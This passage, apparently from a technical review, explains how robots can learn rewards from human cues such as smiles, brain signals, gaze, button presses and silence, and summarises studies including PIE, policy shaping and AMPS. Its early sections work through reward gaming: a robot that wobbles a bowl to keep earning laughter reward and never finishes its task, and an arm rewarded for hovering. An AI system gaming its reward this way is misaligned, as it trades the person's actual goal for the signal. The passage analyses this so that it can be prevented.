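Kim also tried three weights for the brain signal. The default of 0.1 gave slow progress, 0.4 gave moderate gains, and 0.7 gave the best results. However, the recordings came from an experiment designed to provoke ErrPs through the robot's errors. When people are beside a real robot arm, their own mistakes would also trigger ErrPs, and a high weight would amplify these false alarms.

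The formula also risks rewarding the arm when it makes no progress. Because 1 − p is never negative, the arm earns reward at every step as long as it avoids visible mistakes. If the weight simply multiplies this reward, a weight of 0.1 could give the arm almost 100 points for hovering safely for 1,000 steps. Kim's episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so finishing the task early apparently did not stop this reward. In a task that ends on success, the same formula would reward the arm for delaying success.

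### When amusing the person pays more than finishing

The same problem can arise with a smile. Suppose the pizza robot earns 1 point for handing over the mushrooms, which ends its task. It discovers that wobbling the bowl makes the person laugh, and the decoder scores the laugh at 0.2 per step. Let λ be 1 and the discount factor 0.95. Handing over the mushrooms straight away is worth 1. Wobbling forever is worth:

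0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4

A robot that maximises this total will never hand over the mushrooms. The decoder correctly detects that the person is amused, but the person still wants the mushrooms.

In practice, people would stop laughing. If they stop after ten wobbles, the wobbles are worth 1.61 and the mushrooms, now ten steps late, are worth 0.60. The total of about 2.20 is still more than the 1 for delivering immediately, so the robot wobbles the bowl ten times before it delivers.

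A smaller λ can prevent this. With one wobble before the delivery, the robot gains 0.2 × λ but loses 0.05, because a point that arrives one step later is worth only 0.95. Delivering straight away is therefore better if λ is below 0.25. But a designer would have trouble finding this limit in advance, because it depends on how funny the wobble is and how far away the goal is. If the delivery takes ten steps, the final point is worth only 0.63 at the start, so a one-step delay reduces its value by about 0.03 and λ has to be below about 0.16. The discount factor matters even more. At 0.99, a one-step delay loses only 0.01, and even for an immediate delivery λ has to be below 0.05. A robot that gives more weight to future rewards is easier to distract, and a λ small enough to prevent the wobbling may be too small for the reactions to help.

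### Fading the reactions out

One solution is to start with a large λ and let it shrink towards 0. The reactions then help the robot early on, when it rarely reaches the goal, and the task reward determines what it does in the end. But if λ starts at 1 and shrinks at DQN-TAMER's rate, it takes about 13,900 steps to fall below 0.25. At ten steps a second, the robot would keep wobbling for about 23 minutes. A robot that learned from the sum also has to correct its value estimates, which still include the reward from earlier laughter.

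Fading λ makes sense if the task reward already describes everything the person wants, but not if the reactions reveal something it leaves out, such as a preference for putting the pepperoni on before the cheese. Kim suggests the opposite schedule, starting with a low weight so that the robot can explore and raising it later to emphasise the person's preferences. Arakawa and colleagues use reactions as temporary help with a known task, while Kim wants them to shape the final behaviour. Neither study compared the two schedules.

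A robot can also keep the reactions out of its value estimates and use them only to decide which actions to try, which is close to what DQN-TAMER does. In the wobble example, once the robot's estimates are accurate, Q is 1 for delivering and 0.95 for wobbling once and then delivering. The expected laugh adds 0.2 × α_h to the wobble's score, so this robot also wobbles until α_h falls below 0.25. It then stops at once, because Q never included the laughter.

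This works because a DQN estimates the value of each action as if the robot will take the best-known actions afterwards, whatever it does during training. Sarsa, the method behind face valuing, estimates the value of the robot's actual behaviour, so the detours would affect its estimates. Even with a DQN, the robot has to keep trying actions that the reactions discourage, or an early frown at a useful action could stop it from ever discovering the action's value. And since the reactions have no lasting influence, the robot cannot use them to learn preferences that the task reward omits.

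### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer can add a certain kind of reward without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward by entering a state with a high potential and loses reward by leaving it. In the wobble example, let the potential be 0.2 while the person is laughing and 0 otherwise, including after the task has ended. The first wobble makes the person laugh and earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.19. Each further wobble earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.01. Over an endless series of wobbles, the discounted losses add up to −0.19, so the total is 0. Delivering straight away is still worth 1, so wobbling gives the robot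 no advantage.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. Starting from state s₀, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so the two cancel. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0 for this to work. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. It changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

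The simulated observers in the DQN-TAMER study gave feedback of almost this form, with +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away. An agent that went back and forth therefore earned nothing overall, so the simulations were unlikely to reveal a wobble problem, which can arise when a person laughs at every wobble and doesn't cancel the reward afterwards.

To use this method with reactions, a designer has to turn them into potentials, because a decoder scores what has just happened, whereas Φ assigns a value to each state. The designer can treat the person's expression as part of the state, as in the example, or use earlier reactions to estimate how much people like each situation.

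But even a good set of potentials cannot teach the robot a new preference. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a robot with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped robot whose initial value estimates are raised or lowered by the potentials. The reactions therefore only provide a first guess, which the other rewards then correct. This is useful when the other reward is right but the robot rarely receives it. If the pizza robot earns a point for any finished pizza, however, starting with the pepperoni is as good as starting with the cheese, and eye rolls added in this form will not change that. Likewise, if the other reward comes from button presses and the person never presses "bad job" for the early cheese, the best policy according to the presses may still include passing the cheese too early.

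## Treating cues as evidence about what the person wants

Potential-based shaping keeps the robot from wobbling the bowl to get laughs, but it also means the robot learns nothing lasting from them. Another way to avoid the problem is to keep reactions out of the reward and use them as evidence about which reward function the person has in mind. The robot then gets no reward for a laugh. It may still wobble the bowl, but only if it concludes from the laughter that the person likes the mushrooms delivered that way.

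### How a press and a smile change the robot's belief

Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the person wants the pepperoni on before the cheese or the reverse. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. The robot has no reason to favour either, so the odds start at 1. It passes the pepperoni first, and the person presses "good job".

To update its belief, the robot needs the likelihood of that press, which is the probability of seeing it under each preference. If presses match the person's preference 90% of the time, the likelihood is 0.9 for someone who wants the pepperoni first and 0.1 for someone who wants the cheese first. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

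new odds = 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Odds of 9 mean a probability of 9/10, or 90%. Suppose the person also smiles, and smiles match preferences 60% of the time. The ratio for the smile is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, a probability of 93%. The smile adds little because it is only slightly more reliable than chance.

The smile matters more when it comes before any press. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability of "pepperoni first" to 60%, which becomes the prior for the next press. The final odds are still 13.5, because the order of multiplication makes no difference, but the robot has some basis for deciding what to pass next before the person presses anything. After a few presses, the smile hardly matters. Three agreeing presses give odds of 729 without the smile and about 1,094 with it, both equivalent to a probability above 99.8%.

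Unlike in potential-based shaping, the reaction continues to influence the robot's behavior when no other feedback shows what the person wants. A Bayesian robot that has seen an eye roll at the early cheese keeps the resulting belief and can act on it the next evening.

The 60% for the smile would have to come from a decoder, and a designer can't always use the decoder's output directly. A decoder usually estimates the probability that the person approves, given their face, and that estimate already reflects how common approval was in the training data. To recover the likelihood ratio, the designer has to divide the decoder's odds by the odds of approval in that data. If people approved of half the training events, an output of 60% gives 1.5, as above. If they approved of 80%, the training odds were 4, and the same output gives 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The face is then evidence of disapproval, because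 it looks less approving than the average face in the training data. Human teachers tend to praise more than they punish, so unbalanced training data is likely.

### The Boltzmann model and β

A fixed reliability of 90% is too simple for most decisions. People choose more reliably when one option is much better than the other, and they often have more than two options. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann choice model. If a person with reward function r chooses option c from a set of options, the model gives that choice the probability

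P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ in the set, including c. The rationality coefficient β is the assumed reliability with which people's choices follow their preferences. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option.

With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one with these probabilities:

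| β | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The smile in the example therefore has a β of about 0.41 and the press a β of about 2.2. If the person hardly cares about the order and the rewards differ by only 0.1, a β of 2.2 gives a reliability of 55%. Only the product of β and the reward affects the result, so the same β can mean different reliabilities in studies with different reward scales.

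Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this model into a general method for learning from human behaviour. The designer has to specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour each one stands for. If a person switches a robot off, for example, they could instead have done nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot finishing what it had started. The robot can conclude that the person probably preferred the first outcome to the second. In their treatment of approval and disapproval buttons, approval stands for what the robot did and disapproval for what the person had expected it to do.

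Once every signal has a likelihood, the robot can combine them by multiplication, and each signal can have its own β:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, β₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, βₙ)

Researchers continue to build on this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same choice model for teaching across several environments. *MAVRL* (2026) also gives each type of feedback its own likelihood. It treats a rating as a noisy judgment on an ordered scale, so a 4 is better than a 3, but neither number is an amount of reward. A designer could likewise treat a broad smile as a higher rating than a faint one, without deciding how many points each is worth.

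A smile fits this model less well than a press does, because people don't usually pick a smile from a set of options to get a particular behaviour from the robot. Jeon and colleagues accept that their model won't suit every type of feedback, and warn that a robot may learn the wrong reward if the designer misjudges which options the person had. For a spontaneous reaction, it may be safer to measure how often people smile at things they like and dislike, and use those frequencies as the likelihoods.

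### Counting one smile ten times

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that if we already knew the person's preference, seeing one signal would not help us predict the next.

Successive video frames break this condition. If a person is smiling in one frame, they will almost certainly be smiling a tenth of a second later, whatever they think about pepperoni. Suppose a camera records ten frames of the smile, and the program treats each as a separate signal that is right 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, it calculates

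1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

which is a probability of 98%. The smile is still wrong 40% of the time, but it now counts for far more than a deliberate press, which gives odds of only 9. Six frames are enough to outweigh a press. At ten frames a second, a robot with this error would give more weight to a smile of 0.6 seconds than to someone pressing "bad job".

The simplest remedy is to count each reaction once, however many frames it fills. Dividing β by the number of frames has the same effect in this example, because the ratios from ten frames, each with a tenth of the β, multiply to 1.5 again. Both remedies assume that the later frames add no information, though a smile that lasts may be a little more informative than one that flickers. A designer can check this by measuring how often whole reactions are right. If smiles that last a second are right 65% of the time, the ratio for the whole second is 0.65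 / 0.35, or about 1.9, which is as much evidence as roughly one and a half independent frames provide.

The same mistake can also cause both the press and the smile. A person who mistakes the olives for mushrooms may smile and press "good job" because of that error, and the odds of 13.5 are then too high. If the smile always accompanied the press, it would add no evidence, and the correct odds would still be 9.

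### PIE: learning from presses and task actions

Candon and colleagues' pizza system, PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), uses the Boltzmann model. It learns from the person's button presses and task actions, but not from their face, gaze or voice. In the scene with the early cheese, PIE would learn nothing from the eye roll, but it could learn from the person returning the cheese.

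The robot knows which toppings belong on the pizza and which eight features might matter to the person. Six features concern the order of ingredients, and two concern how many may be on the shared worktop at once. The robot doesn't know the weights, the numbers that describe how much the person cares about each feature. PIE assumes that the same weights determine what the person does and what they want the robot to do, so the robot can learn about its own job by watching the person do theirs. The assumption would fail for a person who puts the pepperoni on first but likes to have the cheese within reach from the start.

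At each step the program does the following:

1. The robot acts, and the program records what the person does at the same time.
2. The program stores the person's action as accepted and everything else they could have done as rejected.
3. If the person presses "good job", the program stores the robot's action as accepted and the robot's other possible actions as rejected. If they press "bad job", it does the reverse.
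4. The program adjusts its estimate of the weights to make all the feedback stored so far as likely as possible.

For each piece of feedback, the likelihood is

Σ exp(β × reward) over the accepted actions / Σ exp(β × reward) over all possible actions

and the total likelihood is the product over all the feedback. The program uses one β for presses and another for the person's actions. The reward in the formula includes progress on the pizza as well as the person's preferences, so the robot doesn't mistake a necessary step for a matter of taste. If the person could only have added the sauce, the fraction is 1 for any set of weights, and the robot learns nothing from the sauce.

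The formula also explains why a "bad job" press is less informative than a "good job" press when the robot has several options. Suppose it can pass pepperoni, cheese, mushrooms or olives, β is 1, and passing the ingredient the person wants next is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. The robot is unsure whether the person wants pepperoni or cheese. If it passes the pepperoni and gets a "good job", the likelihood of that press is 0.48 if they want pepperoni and 0.17 if they want cheese, a ratio of 2.7. If it passes the cheese and gets a "bad job", the likelihoods are 0.83 and 0.52, a ratio of only 1.6. The "bad job" press is fairly likely from anyone who doesn't want cheese, including people who want olives.

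The robot can also infer too much from a "good job" press that was only polite. The formula treats the press as if the person had chosen the robot's action over every alternative, when they may only have meant that the action was acceptable.

PIE is not fully Bayesian. It starts with a group of random candidate sets of weights and adjusts each one to maximise the likelihood of the feedback. A fully Bayesian method would give every possible set of weights a probability in proportion to how well it explains the feedback. The spread of PIE's candidates depends partly on where they started, so it doesn't reliably measure how unsure the robot should be.

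### How well PIE learned preferences

Candon and colleagues ran 100 simulated interactions of ten pizzas each, with randomly chosen preferences. They then collected data from 21 people, 16 of them students. Each participant picked a preference from a list and made three pizzas with a robot arm, while a small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to give feedback. The researchers ran the learning algorithm on the recorded data afterwards, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that had adapted to them.

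The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true weights. An action is wrong if it differs from what the robot would have done had it known the person's preferences.

| Feedback used | Error in simulation | Error with real people | Wrong robot actions with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| Task actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

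In simulation, combining the two gave a clearly lower error than either alone. These figures are averages over three values of β, one of which made presses look worse than they were. The simulated person pressed a button at every step and was never wrong, but when β was 0.1, the program treated those presses as almost random, and the error with presses alone reached 0.44. The reported averages imply that this error was about 0.16 at the other two values, compared with 0.09 for the combination, so combining still helps without the unfavourable setting. However, the simulated person also chose their actions by the same Boltzmann model the robot used to interpret them.

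The result was much less certain with real people. The combination again had the lowest error, but an overall test for differences among the three kinds of feedback gave p = 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Presses alone did reliably worse than the average of all three. Candon and colleagues did not directly compare the combination with either signal alone, and they advise caution.

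The robot also made the fewest wrong choices when it ignored the buttons. The gap between 33% and 36% is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the presses did harm, but there is also no sign that they improved the robot's behaviour once it could watch what the person was doing. A more accurate estimate of the weights doesn't always lead to better actions, because some errors in the weights don't change which ingredient the robot passes.

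In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, a dissertation that includes this work, Candon (2026) says that the results with real people need further research. In a separate study in the dissertation, models used facial reactions, gaze and head position to predict which behaviour people preferred. Those reactions could in principle be added to PIE. An eye roll at the early cheese is about the robot's action, so the program would have to compare that action with the robot's other options, as it does for a press. It would also have to store the eye roll once, not once per frame.

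### Adding a teacher's gaze to demonstrations

*Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) combined a social cue with explicit feedback in this way. People were asked to show a robot where to put a ladle, either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. Both instructions led to the same spot, the gap between the bowl and the plate. A robot can't infer from the demonstration alone which object mattered, so it can't work out where to put the ladle once somebody moves the plate.

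The teachers wore glasses that tracked their eyes. They tended to look longer at the object in their instruction, and Saran and colleagues used this to interpret the demonstrations:

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

Here R is a possible reward function, D is the demonstrations and G is the gaze data. The first factor is the likelihood of the demonstrations under the Boltzmann model, and the second is the prior, which depends on gaze. If gaze and demonstrations are independent given the reward, treating gaze as part of the prior is mathematically equivalent to treating it as a second likelihood.

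The prior penalises any reward function that gives less weight to the object the teacher looked at longer. The penalty is the ratio of the two looking times. If a teacher looks at the plate for 6 seconds and the bowl for 2, a reward function that depends mainly on the bowl gets −6/2 = −3, and one that depends mainly on the plate gets 0. The paper sets P(R | G) equal to this penalty, but a probability can't be negative. The formula makes sense if the penalty is the logarithm of an unnormalised probability, in which case −3 multiplies the belief in the bowl by about 0.05.

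The glasses recorded 50 readings a second, but the formula uses only the total looking times, so it doesn't count every reading as new evidence. The ratio is still sensitive to short glances. If the teacher looks at the bowl for only 0.1 seconds, the penalty becomes −60, which rules out the bowl almost completely.

Saran and colleagues tested what the robot had learned on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. They defined loss as how much worse the robot's chosen spot was than the best one under the true instruction. With five demonstrations in which teachers placed the ladle with their own hands, using gaze reduced the loss from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl and from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate. The average reduction was 67%, compared with 54% when teachers moved the robot's arm by hand. Their gaze was less clear when they moved the arm because they kept glancing at the robot's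 gripper.

Most of the benefit came from the bowl, where the robot did badly without gaze. The task suited the method because the experimenters had made the demonstrations ambiguous and had told each teacher which object to use. People who choose for themselves where to put a ladle may not look at the relevant object as consistently. Gaze indicated which object the teacher had in mind but, unlike a smile, not whether they approved of anything the robot did.

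### Choosing β for each kind of feedback

In a Bayesian system, β determines how much influence each signal has, so a wrong value can undo the benefit of combining them. Candon and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the person's actions either fairly noisy (β = 1) or almost perfect (β = 10) and having the robot assume one value or the other. A wrong assumption raised the error, especially when the person's actions were noisy and the robot treated them as almost perfect. Underestimating the reliability of the presses, which were always right in these simulations, mattered less. Assuming a β of 1 instead of 10 for them raised the average error only from 0.10 to 0.12. The error was highest when the robot assumed the wrong β for both signals.

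Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the person never errs, their true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the robot assumes. If they err, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and the robot becomes confident in the wrong reward function.

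For example, suppose a robot sees ten smiles on separate occasions. Each smile indicates the person's true preference 60% of the time, but the robot assumes 90%. If six smiles point to one preference and four to the other, the correct odds in favor of the first are 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of 69%. The robot calculates odds of 9² = 81 and is almost 99% sure. About one time in six, at least six of the ten smiles will be wrong, and the robot will be at least that sure of the wrong preference.

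Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when no good estimate is available. This advice needs care when a robot combines signals, because lowering β for every signal makes the robot more cautious, while lowering it only for presses gives smiles more weight. PIE's error of 0.44 from perfect presses also shows that β can be set too low.

A better solution is to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues do in a calibration phase. They give the person a known goal, ask for feedback as if the person wanted that goal, and choose the β that makes the feedback most likely. In simulated grid worlds, they used four such goals with five pieces of feedback each. When the feedback was very noisy, learning with the fitted β was much better than with the common default of 1, and about as good as with the true β.

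In another test, seven people gave demonstrations by steering through a grid with slippery controls, and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which the controls made difficult, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people nearly always got right. This supports using a separate β for each channel, though seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit usually is.

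Fitting β can't correct every kind of error. In further simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, where the simulated person had systematic biases, a fitted β helped when the person thought too little about the future, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even when it helped, the robot often did much worse than one whose model of the person included the bias. A low β can limit the damage from someone who smiles out of politeness, but it doesn't identify which smiles were polite.

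In their study with real people, Candon and colleagues used a practice pizza to fit one β to each participant's presses and another to their actions. With so little data, the estimate can go badly wrong. If someone presses five times and is right each time, the β that best fits those presses is infinite, and the robot would treat every later press as certain to be right. Yet a person who is right only 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting five in a row right. The designer therefore needs to cap β or start from a reasonable guess based on other people's data.

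Calibrating smiles would be harder. People can press buttons or arrange toppings according to an assigned preference, but they may not frown spontaneously when a robot violates one they don't really hold.

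## Using cues to decide how far to trust a press or a silence

A robot can use social cues without knowing what a smile means. If a cue such as gaze sets only the confidence weight, the explicit feedback alone determines whether the robot raises or lowers its estimate of an action's value. Misreading a smile may lead the robot to take disapproval for approval, but misreading a glance only makes it learn too much or too little from a press, still in the direction the person intended.

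### The policy-shaping rule

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a press as a label on an action, which the trainer considers either right or wrong. They never convert it into a reward. Let Δ be the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" presses that an action has received in a given state, and let C be the assumed probability that a press is correct. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any presses, the probability that it is right is now

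C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With Δ = 3, this gives 99.9% if C is 0.9, but 77% if C is 0.6. C plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model, but it is a probability. If C is 0.5, the result is always 50%, so the robot ignores the presses. If C is below 0.5, the rule reverses their meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) points out that a trainer who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, provided the robot has the right value of C.

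The robot also learns from a task reward, which gives it a second probability for each action. It multiplies this by the probability from the person's feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot has learned from the reward to pass the cheese next with 60% probability and the pepperoni with 40%, and the person has pressed "good job" once for the pepperoni and never for the cheese. With C = 0.9, the products are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the pepperoni and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the cheese, so the robot passes the pepperoni 55% of the time. With C = 0.6, it passes the pepperoni only 44% of the time.

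Further praise hardly changes this, because the 0.9 can only rise to 1 while the cheese stays at 0.5. Griffith and colleagues instead assume in their experiments that each state has exactly one right action, so praise for the pepperoni counts against the cheese. The same single press then raises the pepperoni to 86% with C = 0.9 and to 50% with C = 0.6.

Their trainers were all computer programs, commenting on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Scores were scaled so that 0 is a learner without feedback and 1 is the highest possible reward. When the comments were constant and always correct, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding the same feedback to the reward instead scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in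 Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

In these comparisons the robot had a suitable value of C from the start. Griffith and colleagues also tried wrong values for the trainer who was right 80% of the time. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. However, they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* simulated eight trainers whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A robot that estimated C as it learned did clearly better than one that assumed 0.8 for everyone.

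The rule also treats every press as an independent judgment. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it the same way again. Three "good" presses for the same action may therefore justify much less than 99.9% confidence that it is good. Because the robot counts presses separately for each state, it also learns nothing about situations it hasn't met. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises between similar states. They have tested it in simulation.

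### Letting gaze set C

A "good" press multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and a "bad" press divides them by the same number. C can differ from press to press, so a designer could use a higher C when the person was looking at the robot as it acted.

Suppose presses are right 90% of the time when the person was watching and 60% of the time when they weren't. The pizza maker watches the robot pass the pepperoni on two evenings and presses "good job" each time. On the third evening, they press "bad job" for the same action while reading a message on their phone. Starting from even odds, the odds that passing the pepperoni is right become 9 × 9 / 1.5 = 54 to 1, a probability of 98%. If all three presses had C = 0.9, the odds would be only 9 to 1, or 90%.

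As with β, a designer could measure the two values in a practice session by counting how often presses are correct with and without a look. It is better to sort the presses by the camera's reading of gaze than by where the person was really looking. If the camera's "watching" readings are wrong one time in five, a press with that reading is right only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time, so the robot should use 0.84.

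### Attention-modified policy shaping

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes the best-developed system that combines attention with policy shaping. The system keeps C at 0.9 throughout and instead uses attention to decide which actions the robot tries. The paper gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes, which will probably leave broken glass on the floor if it tries new ways of holding cups while nobody is there to stop it.

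The attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) algorithm keeps two lists for each state, one of actions the teacher has seen and one of actions with more "good" presses than "bad" ones. While the teacher is watching, the robot is equally likely to try an action the teacher hasn't seen or repeat one they approved. When nobody is watching, it chooses only approved actions. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

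In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the simulated teacher paid attention for 20 of 100 attempts, AMPS collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage shrank to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when they watched throughout. Part of the gain probably comes from the robot not experimenting when alone, which avoids penalties straight away.

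Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then had people teach a real robot arm the same task using "Good" and "Bad" buttons. The robot did not sense attention. Participants followed a script in which they gave feedback for ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, and returned for four more. The analysis covers ten people, who each taught one version of the robot. AMPS did slightly better during the session, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued the learning in simulation from where each person had stopped, AMPS was about 14% ahead, but the difference was still not statistically reliable (p = 0.085).

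AMPS also relies heavily on a single press. One "good" press is enough to approve an action, and if C really is 0.9, one such press in ten is wrong. If the mistaken action is the only approved one in a state, the robot will choose it every time the robot acts alone in that state.

A later version, described in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), did sense attention, but crudely. Participants wore a red jacket, and before each action an overhead camera checked for something red in front of the robot's table. The system would have counted someone standing there reading their phone as attentive, and someone watching from across the room as absent.

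This robot could also call the teacher over when it knew no approved action. Twelve people taught it to sort cups while also copying out a list of words. They gave feedback on an average of 3.0 actions per round and copied 77.5% more words than under AMPS, where they decided for themselves when to watch and gave feedback on 5.8 actions. A robot that called them at fixed intervals received feedback on 4.0. The three versions learned about equally well, but with only twelve actions each, a difference would have been hard to detect. The robot reduced the teacher's work by choosing when to call, since the camera only confirmed that the person had arrived.

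### What a silence can mean

People give no feedback on many of a robot's actions. TAMER ignores those actions, and a face-valuing agent counts the silence as a reward of 0. But some trainers' silence is informative. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turn this into a model with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider right, and with probability μ₋ after one they consider wrong. The chance of silence is then

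- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was wrong. A press from the same trainer is stronger evidence, at 19 to 1. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped, and silence is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

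This assumes that the trainer saw the action. A person who wasn't watching is silent whether the action was right or wrong, and a designer can add that possibility to the model. If the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the reward-focused trainer was watching, silence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 = 0.57 after a right action and 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 = 0.93 after a wrong one. The evidence that the action was wrong falls from 6:1 to about 1.6:1. At a 20% chance of watching, it is less than 1.2:1.

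A robot can't assume that everyone teaches with the same strategy. Loftin and colleagues had people teach a cartoon dog to chase rats that approached from twelve positions. In two studies with volunteers, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, usually responded to both right and wrong moves in 93, and relied mainly on punishment in 6. However, the volunteers were recruited partly from dog-training groups. Online workers who taught the same dog responded to both right and wrong moves in 85% of sessions and focused on reward in only 14%.

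Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL estimates each trainer's strategy during the session. Where earlier presses have made the right action clear, it can check whether the trainer's silence tends to follow right or wrong actions, then use that pattern to interpret silence in other situations. In the second volunteer study, it learned the whole task in fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The two versions did not reliably differ up to the point where 75% of the policy was correct, presumably because I-SABL first needs enough presses to identify the strategy. The group also suited the method, since 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused trainer.

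Cederborg and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They showed 26 people recordings of Pac-Man and asked them to mark moves as correct or bad. They were silent about 30% of the time. An agent that learned from their feedback by policy shaping did better when it took silence to mean "good", even when the researchers had told participants that Pac-Man would take it to mean "bad".

This doesn't show that the participants meant "good". The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, so most of the moves were sensible. Marking every recorded move as good, without any feedback from participants, also worked better than marking every move as bad. The study is stronger evidence that policy shaping works with real people. On the harder of two boards, the agent averaged 354 points without feedback, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The human teachers approved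 of several ways to win, whereas the simulated teacher rejected every move that differed from its own plan.

Neither study measured where people were looking. I-SABL could account for some inattention, because a trainer who often looks away has a higher μ₊ and μ₋, which makes every silence less informative. But it would then discount even the silences that came while the trainer was watching. A gaze cue could identify those silences, so that the robot gave them full weight and ignored the rest.

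### Learning from a driver who doesn't take over

Silence can also come from someone who is ready to take over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, consider a person who supervises a self-driving car and takes the wheel only when necessary. Earlier methods learned mostly from how the person drove after taking over. Spencer and colleagues also learn from the time before, when the person chose to leave the car alone.

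Their program gives each action in each state a cost and sets a threshold B for what is good enough. It then divides a drive into three parts:

- While the person doesn't intervene, the program pushes the cost of the car's actions below B. This is weak approval, because the person might have driven differently but saw no need to step in.
- In a short stretch just before the takeover, it pushes the cost above B, since the car was already getting into trouble.
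- During the takeover, it makes the person's action cheaper than any alternative, so that the car learns to copy the recovery.

On real and simulated driving tasks, the system learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human driving.

The method assumes that the person takes over as soon as the car leaves the region they consider good enough. In a ten-second stretch, a driver might look at the radio from the fourth second to the eighth while the car drifts towards the edge of the road, then look up and grab the wheel at the tenth. If the program marks the last 20% before the takeover as bad, it still records four seconds of drifting as good enough. A camera that tracked the driver's gaze would let the program leave those seconds unlabelled. The program would also lose some useful examples of good driving, but it already has plenty of those.

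### Response time as a measure of strength

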